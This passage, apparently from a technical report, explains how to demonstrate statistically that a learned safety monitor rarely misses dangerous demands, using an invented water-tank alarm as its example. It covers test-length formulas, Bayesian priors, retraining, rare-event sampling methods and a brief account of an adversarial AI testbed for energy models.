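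With $p = 0.001$ and $C = 0.95$, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 demands. At 95% confidence, $3/p$ is a good rule of thumb for the number of demands.

| Miss rate to rule out | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% confidence | Years of real tank demands at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 598 |
| 0.002 | 1,497 | 2,301 | 2,994 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 5,990 |
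| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 59,912 |

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular monitor is good enough. That probability would also depend on what the engineers knew before the test.

Targets in this range occur in practice. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that Sizewell B, a British nuclear station, had a target PFD of 0.001 for its primary protection system, which relies on software, and 0.0001 for its hardwired secondary system. The tank has only about five recorded demands, so nearly all of its test cases must come from a simulator.

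### Allowing some misses

A test that allows no misses is short, but it rejects many good monitors. With a true miss rate of 0.0005, half the target, a monitor would pass the 2,995-demand test only about 22% of the time. A longer test can allow a few misses and still support the same claim. If the plan allows up to $r$ misses, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \le 1-C$$

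For a target of 0.001 at 95% confidence, allowing one miss takes about 4,740 demands and allowing two takes about 6,300.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) describes a large test of this kind for a component that detects stop signs in camera images and may miss at most 0.2% of them. The required confidence is 99.99%, much stricter than the usual 95%. With 100,000 test images, all containing a stop sign, the component must miss fewer than 149. A miss rate of exactly 0.2% would produce 200 misses on average, so the limit is about a quarter lower to allow for chance. At the same confidence, a test that allows no misses would need only 4,601 images, but a component with a true miss rate of 0.1% would pass it only about 1% of the time, whereas it would almost certainly pass the larger test.

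The engineers must fix the allowed number of misses before they start. Suppose they plan 2,995 demands, see one miss, and extend the test to 4,742 demands, the number required when one miss is allowed. A monitor with a miss rate of 0.001 can now pass with no misses in the first 2,995 demands or with one miss in all 4,742. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, so the true confidence is about 92.4%.

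Kläs and colleagues also show that even slightly imperfect data lower the miss rate that the test can allow. They assume that the component fails in every use outside the conditions that the test covers, since nobody has tested it there. If 0.05% of uses fall outside those conditions, the test must show a miss rate below about 0.0015 instead of 0.002. Wrong labels have an even larger effect. Each one might hide a miss, so if 0.1% of the images have a wrong label, the test must show fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149, even without any uses outside the tested conditions.

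The tank also has a target of 0.002, and both problems can occur there. If one demand in 500 falls outside the operating envelope, those demands use up the whole allowance before the test begins. A recorded episode can have the wrong label if the gauge read 0.1 m too high, because the water reaches 2.0 m when the gauge shows 2.1 m. If the level is dropping by 0.1 m a minute, the true crossing comes one minute before the recorded one, so an alarm that seemed to come five minutes ahead really came four minutes ahead.

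All these counts assume that the test demands are independent of one another and follow the operational profile, and that the monitor does not change after testing.

### Demands that resemble one another

Suppose the engineers simulate 3,000 supply failures, but take the weather and water use from only 30 recorded afternoons, with 100 failures on each. If the monitor either catches or misses all 100 failures on any given afternoon, the test contains only 30 independent cases. Thirty cases without a miss rule out a miss rate above 0.095 at 95% confidence, whereas 3,000 independent cases without a miss would rule out a rate above about 0.001.

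Salako and Zhao describe partial dependence with a model in which a miss follows a miss with probability $\lambda$. The chance of a test without misses is then

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

When $\lambda = p$, this equals $(1-p)^n$. When $\lambda$ is larger, misses cluster, with long miss-free stretches between them. A monitor with a miss rate of 0.001 and $\lambda = 0.8$ would pass the 2,995-demand test about 55% of the time instead of 5%. At $\lambda = 1$, every outcome repeats the first, so more tests provide no more information.

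Consecutive cases from a log are not independent, because a single heat wave or faulty sensor affects many of them. Drawing complete episodes at random, each with its own weather, water use and fault, avoids most of this dependence.

### What stress does to the result

The operational profile is the hardest of the three assumptions to defend. Suppose that 1% of the tank's demands happen under stress, such as a supply failure on the hottest afternoon, and that the monitor misses 5% of those and 0.01% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

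$$0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0006$$

which meets a target of 0.001. In a drought year the stressed share rises to 10%:

$$0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.005$$

The monitor's miss rate on each kind of demand is unchanged, but its overall miss rate is now five times the target. It exceeds the target once stressed demands make up more than about 1.8% of the total. An owner who relies on the 0.0006 figure is therefore relying on a forecast of the weather and the plant's condition.

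Suppose the engineers take all 2,995 test demands from calm operation. The monitor passes with probability $0.9999^{2995}$, or about 74%, and if it does, the engineers will report a miss rate below 0.001 with 95% confidence. That bound is correct for calm demands. If they had sampled from the drought year instead, they would have expected about 15 misses, and the chance of seeing none would have been less than one in a million.

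Even a sample with the ordinary 1% share of stressed demands contains only about 30 of them, which may be enough to reveal the weakness but is too few to measure it well.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs for complex systems such as automated driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use. Learned models also fail unevenly across inputs, so even a large sample can miss the region where failures occur. The tank is far simpler than a road, but the share of stressed demands still depends on heat, wear and maintenance, and five recorded demands are too few to estimate it. If none of the five was stressed, the true share could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

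### Testing each kind of demand separately

The engineers can make the claim less sensitive to the profile by dividing the demands into strata, such as calm weather, extreme outflow and sensor faults, and testing each one separately. With $w_i$ as the share of stratum $i$ in use and $p_i$ as the miss rate within it, the overall miss rate is

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

If every $p_i$ is below 0.001, then $p$ is too, whatever the shares are, so the owner no longer has to predict how many demands will be stressed.

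Bounding the miss rate separately in each stratum takes more tests. Five strata need 2,995 demands each, or 14,975 in total, but each of the five bounds then has its own 5% chance of error. To be 95% confident in all five together, the engineers can test each at 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 demands per stratum, or 23,015 in total.

The test needs fewer demands if the owner can justify an upper limit on the share that occur under stress. Suppose there are two strata, calm and stressed, and stress will never account for more than 10% of demands. The engineers can then accept a miss rate of up to 0.0025 under stress if they show that the rate in calm conditions is below about 0.00083, since $0.1 \times 0.0025 + 0.9 \times 0.00083 \approx 0.001$. Showing each with 97.5% confidence takes 1,474 stressed and 4,425 calm demands, or about 5,900 in total. Requiring 0.001 in both strata would take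 7,376.

Showing that a monitor is bad takes far fewer tests than showing that it is good. If a monitor misses 5% of stressed demands, a sample of 59 is enough to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. It therefore makes sense to begin with the stressed strata.

Within each stratum, the test demands must still resemble those in use. A stratum for sensor faults that contains only stuck gauges provides no evidence about drifting ones. A kind of demand that nobody thought of, such as the reverse flow after a pipe break, has no stratum. Little research covers this kind of testing for learned models. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, described testing by operational profile as still in its infancy for machine learning and knew of only two recent works that explicitly used a profile.

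### The limits set out in 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot support the most demanding claims. Both deal with software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as aircraft controls, where designers aim for failure probabilities around $10^{-9}$ per hour.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long such a test would take. If a system's probability of failure in a ten-hour mission is $10^{-9}$, its mean time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1,141,550 years on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

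Butler and Finelli then consider whether finding and repairing faults could shorten the testing. Reliability growth models estimate the failure rate after the latest repair by extrapolating from the rates after earlier repairs. They fitted such a model to data from six programs. For one program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

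Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a period of perfect operation is worth. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, they derive the probability that a program which has run for a time $t_0$ without failure will run for a further time $t$:

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running for another thousand without failure, and establishing the same chance for $10^9$ hours requires observing $10^9$ hours without failure. The formula for demands is nearly the same. If every miss rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, a tank monitor that has passed 2,995 demands has a 50% chance of passing all of the next 2,995.

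Littlewood and Strigini also consider a development method's track record as evidence. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes that is about 92%, far too low to support a claim that failures are very rare. They conclude that no method then available could validate ultra-high reliability in complex software, and that designers should build systems that do not require it. They cite draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry that barred safety cases from assuming a PFD below $10^{-4}$ for safety-critical software.

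These arguments are sound, but they do not rule out the tank's target of 0.002. Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, sixteen days of testing would support a claim that otherwise takes over a million years. They did not think this would help with aircraft controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. A protective function with one demand every two years is much closer to the exception. If the simulator runs one episode a second, the 2,995 demands take fifty minutes.

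Computing time is therefore no obstacle for the tank, but the simulated demands have to be realistic. A flaw in the simulator can easily throw off the estimated miss rate by more than 0.0001, so more runs add little at that level.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, though it also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. SIL 4 begins just below a PFD of 0.0001, so even the weakest SIL 4 claim needs nearly 30,000 demands without a miss.

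### Shortening the test with prior evidence

Engineers seldom begin a test knowing nothing. A Bayesian analysis lets them count what they already know. They treat the PFD as an unknown quantity $X$ and describe their beliefs about it before the test by a probability density $f(x)$, the prior. After $n$ demands without a miss, their confidence that $X$ is at most $p$ is

$$P(X \le p \mid n) = \frac{\int_0^p (1-x)^n f(x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 (1-x)^n f(x)\,dx}$$

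If every value of $X$ seemed equally likely beforehand, 95% confidence that $X$ is at most 0.001 takes 2,994 demands, one fewer than before. With the stronger prior $f(x) = 2000(1-x)^{1999}$, it takes only 995. This prior has the same effect as 1,999 successful tests and makes the engineers 86% sure of meeting the target before they start testing. Because most of the final confidence then comes from the prior, a regulator has good reason to ask how the engineers chose it.

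Few people can justify an exact curve for $f(x)$. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as being 90% sure that the PFD is below some value, and the method finds the prior that satisfies them and gives the least favourable result. Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the tank monitor's miss rate is at most $\varepsilon$, a value below the target $p$. In the worst case, a good monitor has a miss rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ and a bad one is only just worse than $p$, because that makes the two hardest to tell apart. After $n$ demands without a miss, the confidence in $p$ is then at least

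$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

With $\theta = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $p = 0.001$, the engineers reach 95% confidence after 830 successful demands. With $\theta = 0.5$ they need 3,270, more than in the ordinary test. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the system meets the target, so that $\varepsilon = p$, confidence stays at 90% after any number of successes. Prior evidence can therefore shorten the test only if it supports a miss rate lower than $p$.

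Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the choice of prior matters. They ask how many demands a program must handle before it has a 99% chance of handling the next 46. If every probability of failure on demand (PFD) was equally likely beforehand, the program must handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If they keep only the probabilities this prior gives to three ranges of the PFD, and take the worst case that fits them, the number rises to 46,861. With one failure during the test, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. If the assessor's beliefs are too vague, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, and no number of successes can raise it.

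Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who doubts that test results are independent, and thinks there is a 5% chance that successes and failures cluster. As tests without failure accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the PFD target rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very long perfect record begins to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the checking software missed failures. This worst case depends on the assessor being unable to rule out that the tests merely repeat the first result. The remedy is evidence about the test itself, for example from planting known failures and confirming that the checking software finds them.

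### What the prior can rest on

For ordinary software, an assessor can base a prior on the development process, analysis of the code and the record of similar products. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that the PFD is at most 0.001, partly because the developers had to meet SIL 3. An assessor may also assign some probability to the software having no faults, which makes a run of successes much more persuasive.

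Much of this evidence is missing or weak for a learned model. Reviewing a neural network's code reveals little about its forecasts, which depend on weights learned from the training data. A probability of perfection is also hard to defend, since Bensalem and colleagues hold that failures of learned models are too easy to find. The record of similar monitors at other plants helps only if the plants and training data are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software.

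Dong and colleagues build a prior from the model itself. They estimate how often a classifier gives wrong answers in small regions around known inputs, and weight these estimates by how often each region occurs in use. This ties the prior to measurements, but the prior depends on the same operational profile as the test, so both will be too optimistic if the profile contains too little stress. Their method is also for classifiers and would need adapting for a monitor that forecasts a level.

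A proof about the network could support a stronger prior. If the proof shows that the tank forecast stays within 0.1 m of the water-balance equation throughout the envelope, the assessor has good reason to expect few misses there. It gives little evidence about misses when a leak bypasses the outflow meter, so a careful assessor would use it only in the prior for demands without such faults.

Accuracy on training data is poor evidence of the miss rate, because the model has already adjusted to that data. The engineers also cannot use the same test demands both to form the prior and to update it.

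### After retraining

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. When the tank's engineers retrain the network on new records, its weights can change throughout, and so can its forecasts in situations that the new records do not contain. The 2,995 successes came from the old network, so they do not bound the retrained network's miss rate. A monitor that keeps learning during operation never completes a count, because each update produces a new version.

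After a failed test, fixing the fault and restarting from zero can be more lenient than counting the earlier failure, as Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997. Salako and Muhammad explain that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing, which is why the total rises to 9,229 in their example. This still assumes that the fix did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can add a fault of any size, and it is difficult to show that retraining a network on its missed episodes made nothing else worse.

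The missed episodes also lose their value as tests once they are in the training data. Repeated testing makes it more likely that a bad model passes by luck. If engineers test twenty bad candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Engineers should draw fresh demands for the final version and report how many versions they tested.

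Starting the count again may take only an hour with a simulator, but it takes much longer when the evidence comes from real demands, so owners will want to keep that evidence. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply conservative Bayesian inference to cases where a new program replaces an older one and is expected to improve on it. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends this approach to a wider range of claims of improvement. Both methods require evidence that the new system is likely to be at least as good as the old one, and higher average accuracy is not enough to show this for rare demands.

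For the tank, a proof could provide the link. The monitor sounds when its forecast is below the alarm threshold, so switching to the new network can prevent an alarm only if the new forecast is higher than the old one. Suppose the engineers prove that, for every input in the envelope, the new network's forecast is never more than 2 cm above the old one's. If they raise the threshold from 2.00 to 2.02 m, the new monitor will sound whenever the old one would have, because the new forecast is below 2.02 m whenever the old one is below 2.00 m. Every demand within the envelope that the old monitor passed then counts for the new one as well, but the higher threshold will cause some extra false alarms.

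## Searching simulations for rare failures

In a sampled test, the tank monitor handles most demands easily, so most runs reveal little. Engineers can instead steer the simulator towards demands that the monitor is likely to miss. They may do this to find a miss they can study and repair, or to estimate how often misses occur. Finding a miss is not enough to establish how often they occur.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of an automated test that finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain for which an aircraft's terrain warning sounds too late. That proves the fault exists, but a certification authority also needs to know how often aircraft meet this combination. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove safety, because it may have missed the cases that cause one. Engineers also can't use this result to bound the miss rate,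 because the search did not draw its cases from the operational profile.

### Steering towards a miss

Falsification is a search for an input that violates the safety property. One such input refutes the claim that the property always holds. To guide the search, the engineers need a score that measures how close each simulated demand came to a miss. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) explain in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* that such a score, or fitness function, turns the search into an optimisation problem.

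For the invented tank, the engineers can take the lowest forecast that the network issues between ten and five minutes before the level crosses 2.0 m, and subtract 2.0 m. A negative score means a timely alarm, and a score of zero or more means a miss. The search then has three steps:

1. The simulator runs a few supply failures with different outflows, starting levels and gauge errors, and scores each one.
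2. An optimiser proposes new conditions, mostly close to those with the highest scores.
3. The simulator runs these too, and the cycle repeats until a score reaches zero or the computing budget runs out.

Suppose an ordinary supply failure scores −0.5 m. Raising the outflow to 3 m³ a minute brings the score to −0.1 m, and then lowering the starting level to 2.8 m brings it to +0.1 m, which is a miss. In that run the water reaches 2.0 m after five minutes and twenty seconds, so the network had twenty seconds to detect the failure. With a starting level below 2.75 m, the water reaches 2.0 m in less than five minutes, and no monitor could warn in time. An unrestricted search will return many such cases. They are real hazards, but a better network would not help with them, so the owner needs a larger tank or a faster reserve supply.

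An optimiser can also get stuck. If a frozen level gauge causes a miss but a slightly inaccurate one barely affects the score, the scores from earlier runs won't guide the search towards the frozen gauge.

Falsification often returns far-fetched failures, such as five unrelated faults in the same minute. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a notable early use, in which Lee and colleagues looked for the likeliest paths to a mid-air collision with a prototype collision-avoidance system. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$ the program chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gauge error. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses some of it for unlikely disturbances.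 If the disturbances are independent, it is in effect looking for the failure with the largest

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t)$$

Suppose the tank's gauge has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the monitor misses a demand if its last five readings are too high by 10 cm in total. A single error of 10 cm would cause a miss, and so would five errors of 2 cm. The sum above is higher by 10 for the five small errors, which makes that pattern $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. The engineers should therefore worry more about small persistent errors than about a single large one. They still don't know the miss rate, because thousands of less likely patterns may together contribute more than the most likely one.

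### Reweighting a biased sample

To estimate a miss rate $p$ by plain sampling, the engineers draw demands from the operational profile and divide the misses by the number of runs $n$. The relative standard error $r$ of the result is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so they need

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p\,r^2}$$

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes 100 million runs with plain random sampling, or more than three years at one run a second. About three million runs without a failure could rule out a higher rate, but they would not measure the rate.

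Detailed simulators are often much slower than that. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) studies faults that usually pass without harm but occasionally overload a distant line or transformer. Estimating a probability of about 0.001 to within 10% takes around 100,000 runs. The standard detailed simulation needs about half a minute of computing for each simulated second of a 240-node grid. At that speed, 100,000 runs of ten simulated seconds each would take almost a year.

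Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing demands from a different distribution $Q$, the proposal, which contains more of the dangerous ones. Each miss then counts with a weight that corrects for the bias. If $P(x)$ is the probability of demand $x$ in real use, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\text{miss on } x_i\}\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

On average, this estimate equals the true miss rate, provided that $Q$ assigns nonzero probability to every possible demand that the monitor can miss.

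Suppose 1% of the tank's demands happen under high outflow, and the monitor misses 5% of those and none of the others. The miss rate is 0.0005, and plain sampling needs about 200,000 runs to estimate it to within 10%. If the engineers draw 90% of their runs from high outflow and weight each miss by 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, they need about 2,100 runs for the same precision.

The reduction in runs depends on the engineers being right about where the misses are. If the monitor also misses 0.01% of the calm demands, each of those misses has a weight of 0.99/0.1 = 9.9, so each one sampled shifts the estimate substantially. The same proposal then needs about 275,000 runs, compared with 167,000 for plain sampling.

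A bad proposal can also leave a whole failure region almost unsampled. If the monitor that misses only high-outflow demands also misses every demand with a frozen gauge, and frozen gauges affect 0.2% of demands, its true miss rate rises to 0.0025, above the owner's target of 0.002. The engineers have not thought of frozen gauges, and their proposal samples them with a probability of only 0.01%. With 2,000 runs, there is an 82% chance that none includes a frozen gauge. The engineers then see about 90 misses, all from high outflow, and report a miss rate of 0.0005 with a standard error of about 10%. This estimate looks precise and meets the target, but the true rate is five times higher. If one run does include a frozen gauge, it has a weight of 20 and raises the estimate to about 0.0105. The estimate is correct on average only because occasional large overestimates balance many underestimates.

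The reported error is calculated from the spread of the weighted results, so it cannot account for regions the engineers have not sampled. As a precaution, they can draw half of the runs from the operational profile. No weight can then exceed 2, and the chance of missing the frozen gauge in 2,000 runs drops from 82% to about 12%. This does not help if the simulator cannot produce a frozen gauge.

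The engineers can also use the results to adjust the proposal. In the cross-entropy method, they run a batch, keep the demands with the worst scores, move the proposal towards them and repeat. Almada and colleagues use 20 rounds of 250 runs and keep the worst 25 in each round. They then fix the proposal and draw a fresh batch for the estimate. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) states that the saving depends on a suitable family of proposals. If the family can represent only one cluster of failures, the method will tend to settle on the first cluster it finds.

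Almada and colleagues run the search on a much simpler grid model instead of the slow simulator. They fitted this model to detailed simulations of faults on 25 lines and checked it on 25 others. The search covers 329 lines, most of which they did not check. They keep the sampling error separate from the simple model's error, which more runs cannot reduce.

### Approaching the failure in stages

Subset simulation needs no advance guess about where the failures are. It splits a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. Let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_q$ be events of increasing severity, each contained in the one before, with $F_q$ as the miss itself. Then

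$$P(F_q) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_q \mid F_{q-1})$$

If each factor is 0.1, six stages reach a probability of one in a million. For the tank, the engineers would simulate 1,000 demands and keep the 100 with the highest scores. Suppose these all score above −0.3 m. The engineers then make small random changes to the 100 demands, accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that preserves the operational profile and keeps the score from falling below −0.3 m. This technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, yields 900 more demands. They keep the 100 highest-scoring demands again and repeat the process until at least a tenth of the demands are misses.

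*SCARCE* (2026) states that the computation required by the method grows with $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of failure, compared with $1/p$ for plain sampling. The method's advantage is therefore small for moderately rare failures but becomes very large as failures get extremely rare.

*Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2025) tested subset simulation on a small model grid with three generators and two wind farms. In every simulation, a short circuit occurs and a line opens six cycles later to clear it. The wind speeds and three loads vary at random. The score is the longest clearing delay the grid could survive minus the actual delay, so a negative score means the generators fall out of step. The researchers ran each method 100 times, with about 3,700 simulations per run, and used one plain run of 100,000 simulations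 as a benchmark.

| | Subset simulation | Plain sampling | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations per run | 3,700 | 3,700 | 100,000 |
| Average estimate of the failure probability | 0.000489 | 0.000443 | 0.000480 |
| Relative variation of the estimate | 33% | 69% | 14% |
| Unstable cases found per run | 489 | 1.6 | 48 |

Of the 100 plain runs, 22 produced no unstable case, so they estimated the probability as zero. By the formula above, plain sampling would need about 19,000 simulations to reduce the variation to 33%, so subset simulation needed about a fifth as many at this probability.

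The larger benefit was having failures to study. Most unstable cases had an unusually low load at one node. When Liu and colleagues raised that load to at least 85 MW in the benchmark cases, 47 of the 48 failures disappeared. Raising either of the other two loads removed only four or six failures.

Liu and colleagues' grid has five uncertain inputs, and they leave larger systems to future work. The method also depends on failures having near-misses around them. A gauge is either frozen or not, so the first 1,000 demands may include none with a frozen gauge, and no small change to an ordinary demand will produce one. The engineers should simulate discrete faults like this as separate groups.

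### Learning from weaker versions of the model

Sometimes a simulation's only result is pass or fail, with no score to guide the search. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this by recording the starting conditions under which earlier versions of a model failed during training. Early versions fail much more often than the finished one, so these records contain enough failures to train a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the model failed. To estimate a failure rate, they used the predictions to build the proposal distribution for importance sampling.

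The experiments tested a driver in a racing simulator, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, and a simulated human body that had to stay upright. The table shows the median number of runs needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | Plain sampling | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
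| Body: find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driver: estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Body: estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The reported median savings in runs over plain sampling were 198-fold and 3,100-fold for finding a failure, but only about 14-fold and 34-fold for estimating the failure rate. Estimation saves less because it has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. For the simulated body, plain sampling would have needed more runs than the training itself to have even a 95% chance of finding a single failure.

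Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the chance of failure under some conditions, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. This is the same frozen-gauge problem, except that a network now chooses the proposal distribution. They suggest also running plain sampling, which at most doubles the computation, and using the plain-sampling estimate if it finds several failures.

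The method also assumes that the finished model fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. Vardhan and Sztipanovits tested the method independently on a learned braking system and found that the predictor's quality varied widely from one training process to another. They suggest this is because models don't improve steadily during training, so early failures can be a poor guide to later ones. The search was still much faster than plain sampling, needing an average of 24 runs per failure over ten failures, compared with 30,298. A model of where past failures cluster, which they propose as an addition or replacement, needed six.

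Engineers could apply this method to the tank by saving copies of the network during training and recording which simulated demands each copy misses. If the early copies failed mainly on hot afternoons and further training fixed those failures, a predictor trained on them would still direct the search to hot afternoons.

### Combining proof with sampling

Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of runs by first proving what they can. Their tool, DiSE, divides a program's inputs into regions along the branches in its code. For each region, a solver tries to prove that every input gives the same result. If it succeeds, the tool calculates the probability of the region exactly and runs no tests there. In regions where the solver fails, the tool draws samples from inside the region only. At each step it chooses whichever action, proof or sampling, promises the larger reduction in uncertainty for its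 cost. In the published experiments, the half-width of the final interval is

$$h = \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + W_{\text{open}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the uncertainty from sampling and $W_{\text{open}}$ is the total probability of the regions that have neither a proof nor a sample.

In one example, a monitoring program can fail only if its input is at least 50, which happens about once in 176 uses. One call to the solver shows that smaller inputs can't cause a failure, and every sample is then drawn from the region where a failure is possible.

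How much DiSE saves over plain sampling depends on the program. To decide whether a load classifier met a reliability limit, DiSE needed about 520 runs however close the limit was to the true rate. When the limit was within 0.0005 of the true rate, plain sampling had not reached a decision after 200,000 runs. On 126 standard test programs, however, DiSE gave the narrower interval for 64 and plain sampling for 62, with the same budget of runs. Plain sampling was more efficient for events with a probability above about 1%.

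Ray and Thakkar also address a weakness in how researchers usually report rare-event estimates. Sampling until the estimate looks stable makes an ordinary confidence interval less reliable than its stated confidence level, just as extending a test after a miss does. DiSE uses intervals that stay valid whenever the user stops sampling. Importance sampling can also provide such intervals if the weights have a known upper limit.

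DiSE handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs that vary independently, and it assumes the operational profile is known exactly. The tank monitor's 240 readings are real numbers and strongly related to one another, so DiSE in its present form could not analyse the monitor. The principle still applies. If the engineers prove that the monitor never misses a calm demand, and calm demands make up at least 90% of the total, they only have to show a miss rate below 0.02 on the remaining demands to show that the overall rate is below 0.002. At 95% confidence, this takes 149 demands without a miss instead of 1,497.

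### Extrapolating from near-misses

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of events more severe than any in the data. For the tank, the engineers choose a high score $u$ and look only at the demands that exceed it. If $u$ is high enough, the excess $y$ over $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution for a wide range of underlying distributions:

$$P(S > u + y \mid S > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

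Here $S$ is the score, $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses and $\xi$ sets how quickly the tail thins out. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

Suppose the engineers simulate 2,000 demands and see no miss, but 40 demands, or 2%, score above −0.2 m, which puts them within 0.2 m of a miss. With $\sigma = 0.04$ m and $\xi = 0$, the estimated miss rate is $0.02 \times e^{-5}$, or about 0.00013. With $\xi = 0.1$ it is 0.00035, and with $\xi = -0.1$ it is 0.00002. Forty near-misses are too few to distinguish these values of $\xi$, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of at least 17, though it still uses information that a count of zero misses leaves out.

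The method assumes that whatever produces the near-misses also produces the failures. This is often untrue in a process plant, where equipment and physics change at particular thresholds. For example, a pressure vessel might have a relief valve that opens at 10 bar. An engineer has a thousand recorded pressure peaks, all below 10 bar, and wants the probability of a peak above 12 bar. Above 10 bar, the pressure depends on whether the valve opens and how much it can discharge, but the valve was closed in every record, so the data contain no information about either. If the valve works, the extrapolated probability is probably too high. It may be far too low if the escaping fluid blocks the discharge pipe, or if the heat that raised the pressure also starts a chemical reaction.

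Checking the fit to the records cannot reveal this problem, because all the records come from below the threshold. The engineer can use the theory to estimate how often the pressure reaches 10 bar, but needs separate evidence on how the valve performs. The float switch at 2.2 m would create a similar threshold in the tank, because how often the level falls below 2.0 m would also depend on the switch.

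### The Mjölnir testbed

In April 2026 the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed for models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model and run a range of adversarial tests on it. Such tests look for inputs that make a model go wrong, including inputs that an intruder might create. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an intruder gets in. Utilities can also compare several models under the same tests.

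A successful attack is evidence that the model has a particular weakness, and a comparison is evidence that one model resists the chosen attacks better than another. Both can help a utility decide which model to buy or what to repair.

Testers cannot calculate a probability of failure on demand from these results. If 30% of the attacks on the tank monitor suppress its alarm, that figure depends on which attacks the testers chose, and nobody knows how often an intruder will try them. If no attack succeeds, the result covers only the attacks tested, and a more skilled attacker may find one that works. The uploaded model is also just one part of the protective function. An attack that works on the model alone may fail at the plant because a second level gauge exposes the false readings, and a test of the model would miss an attack on the alarm line.

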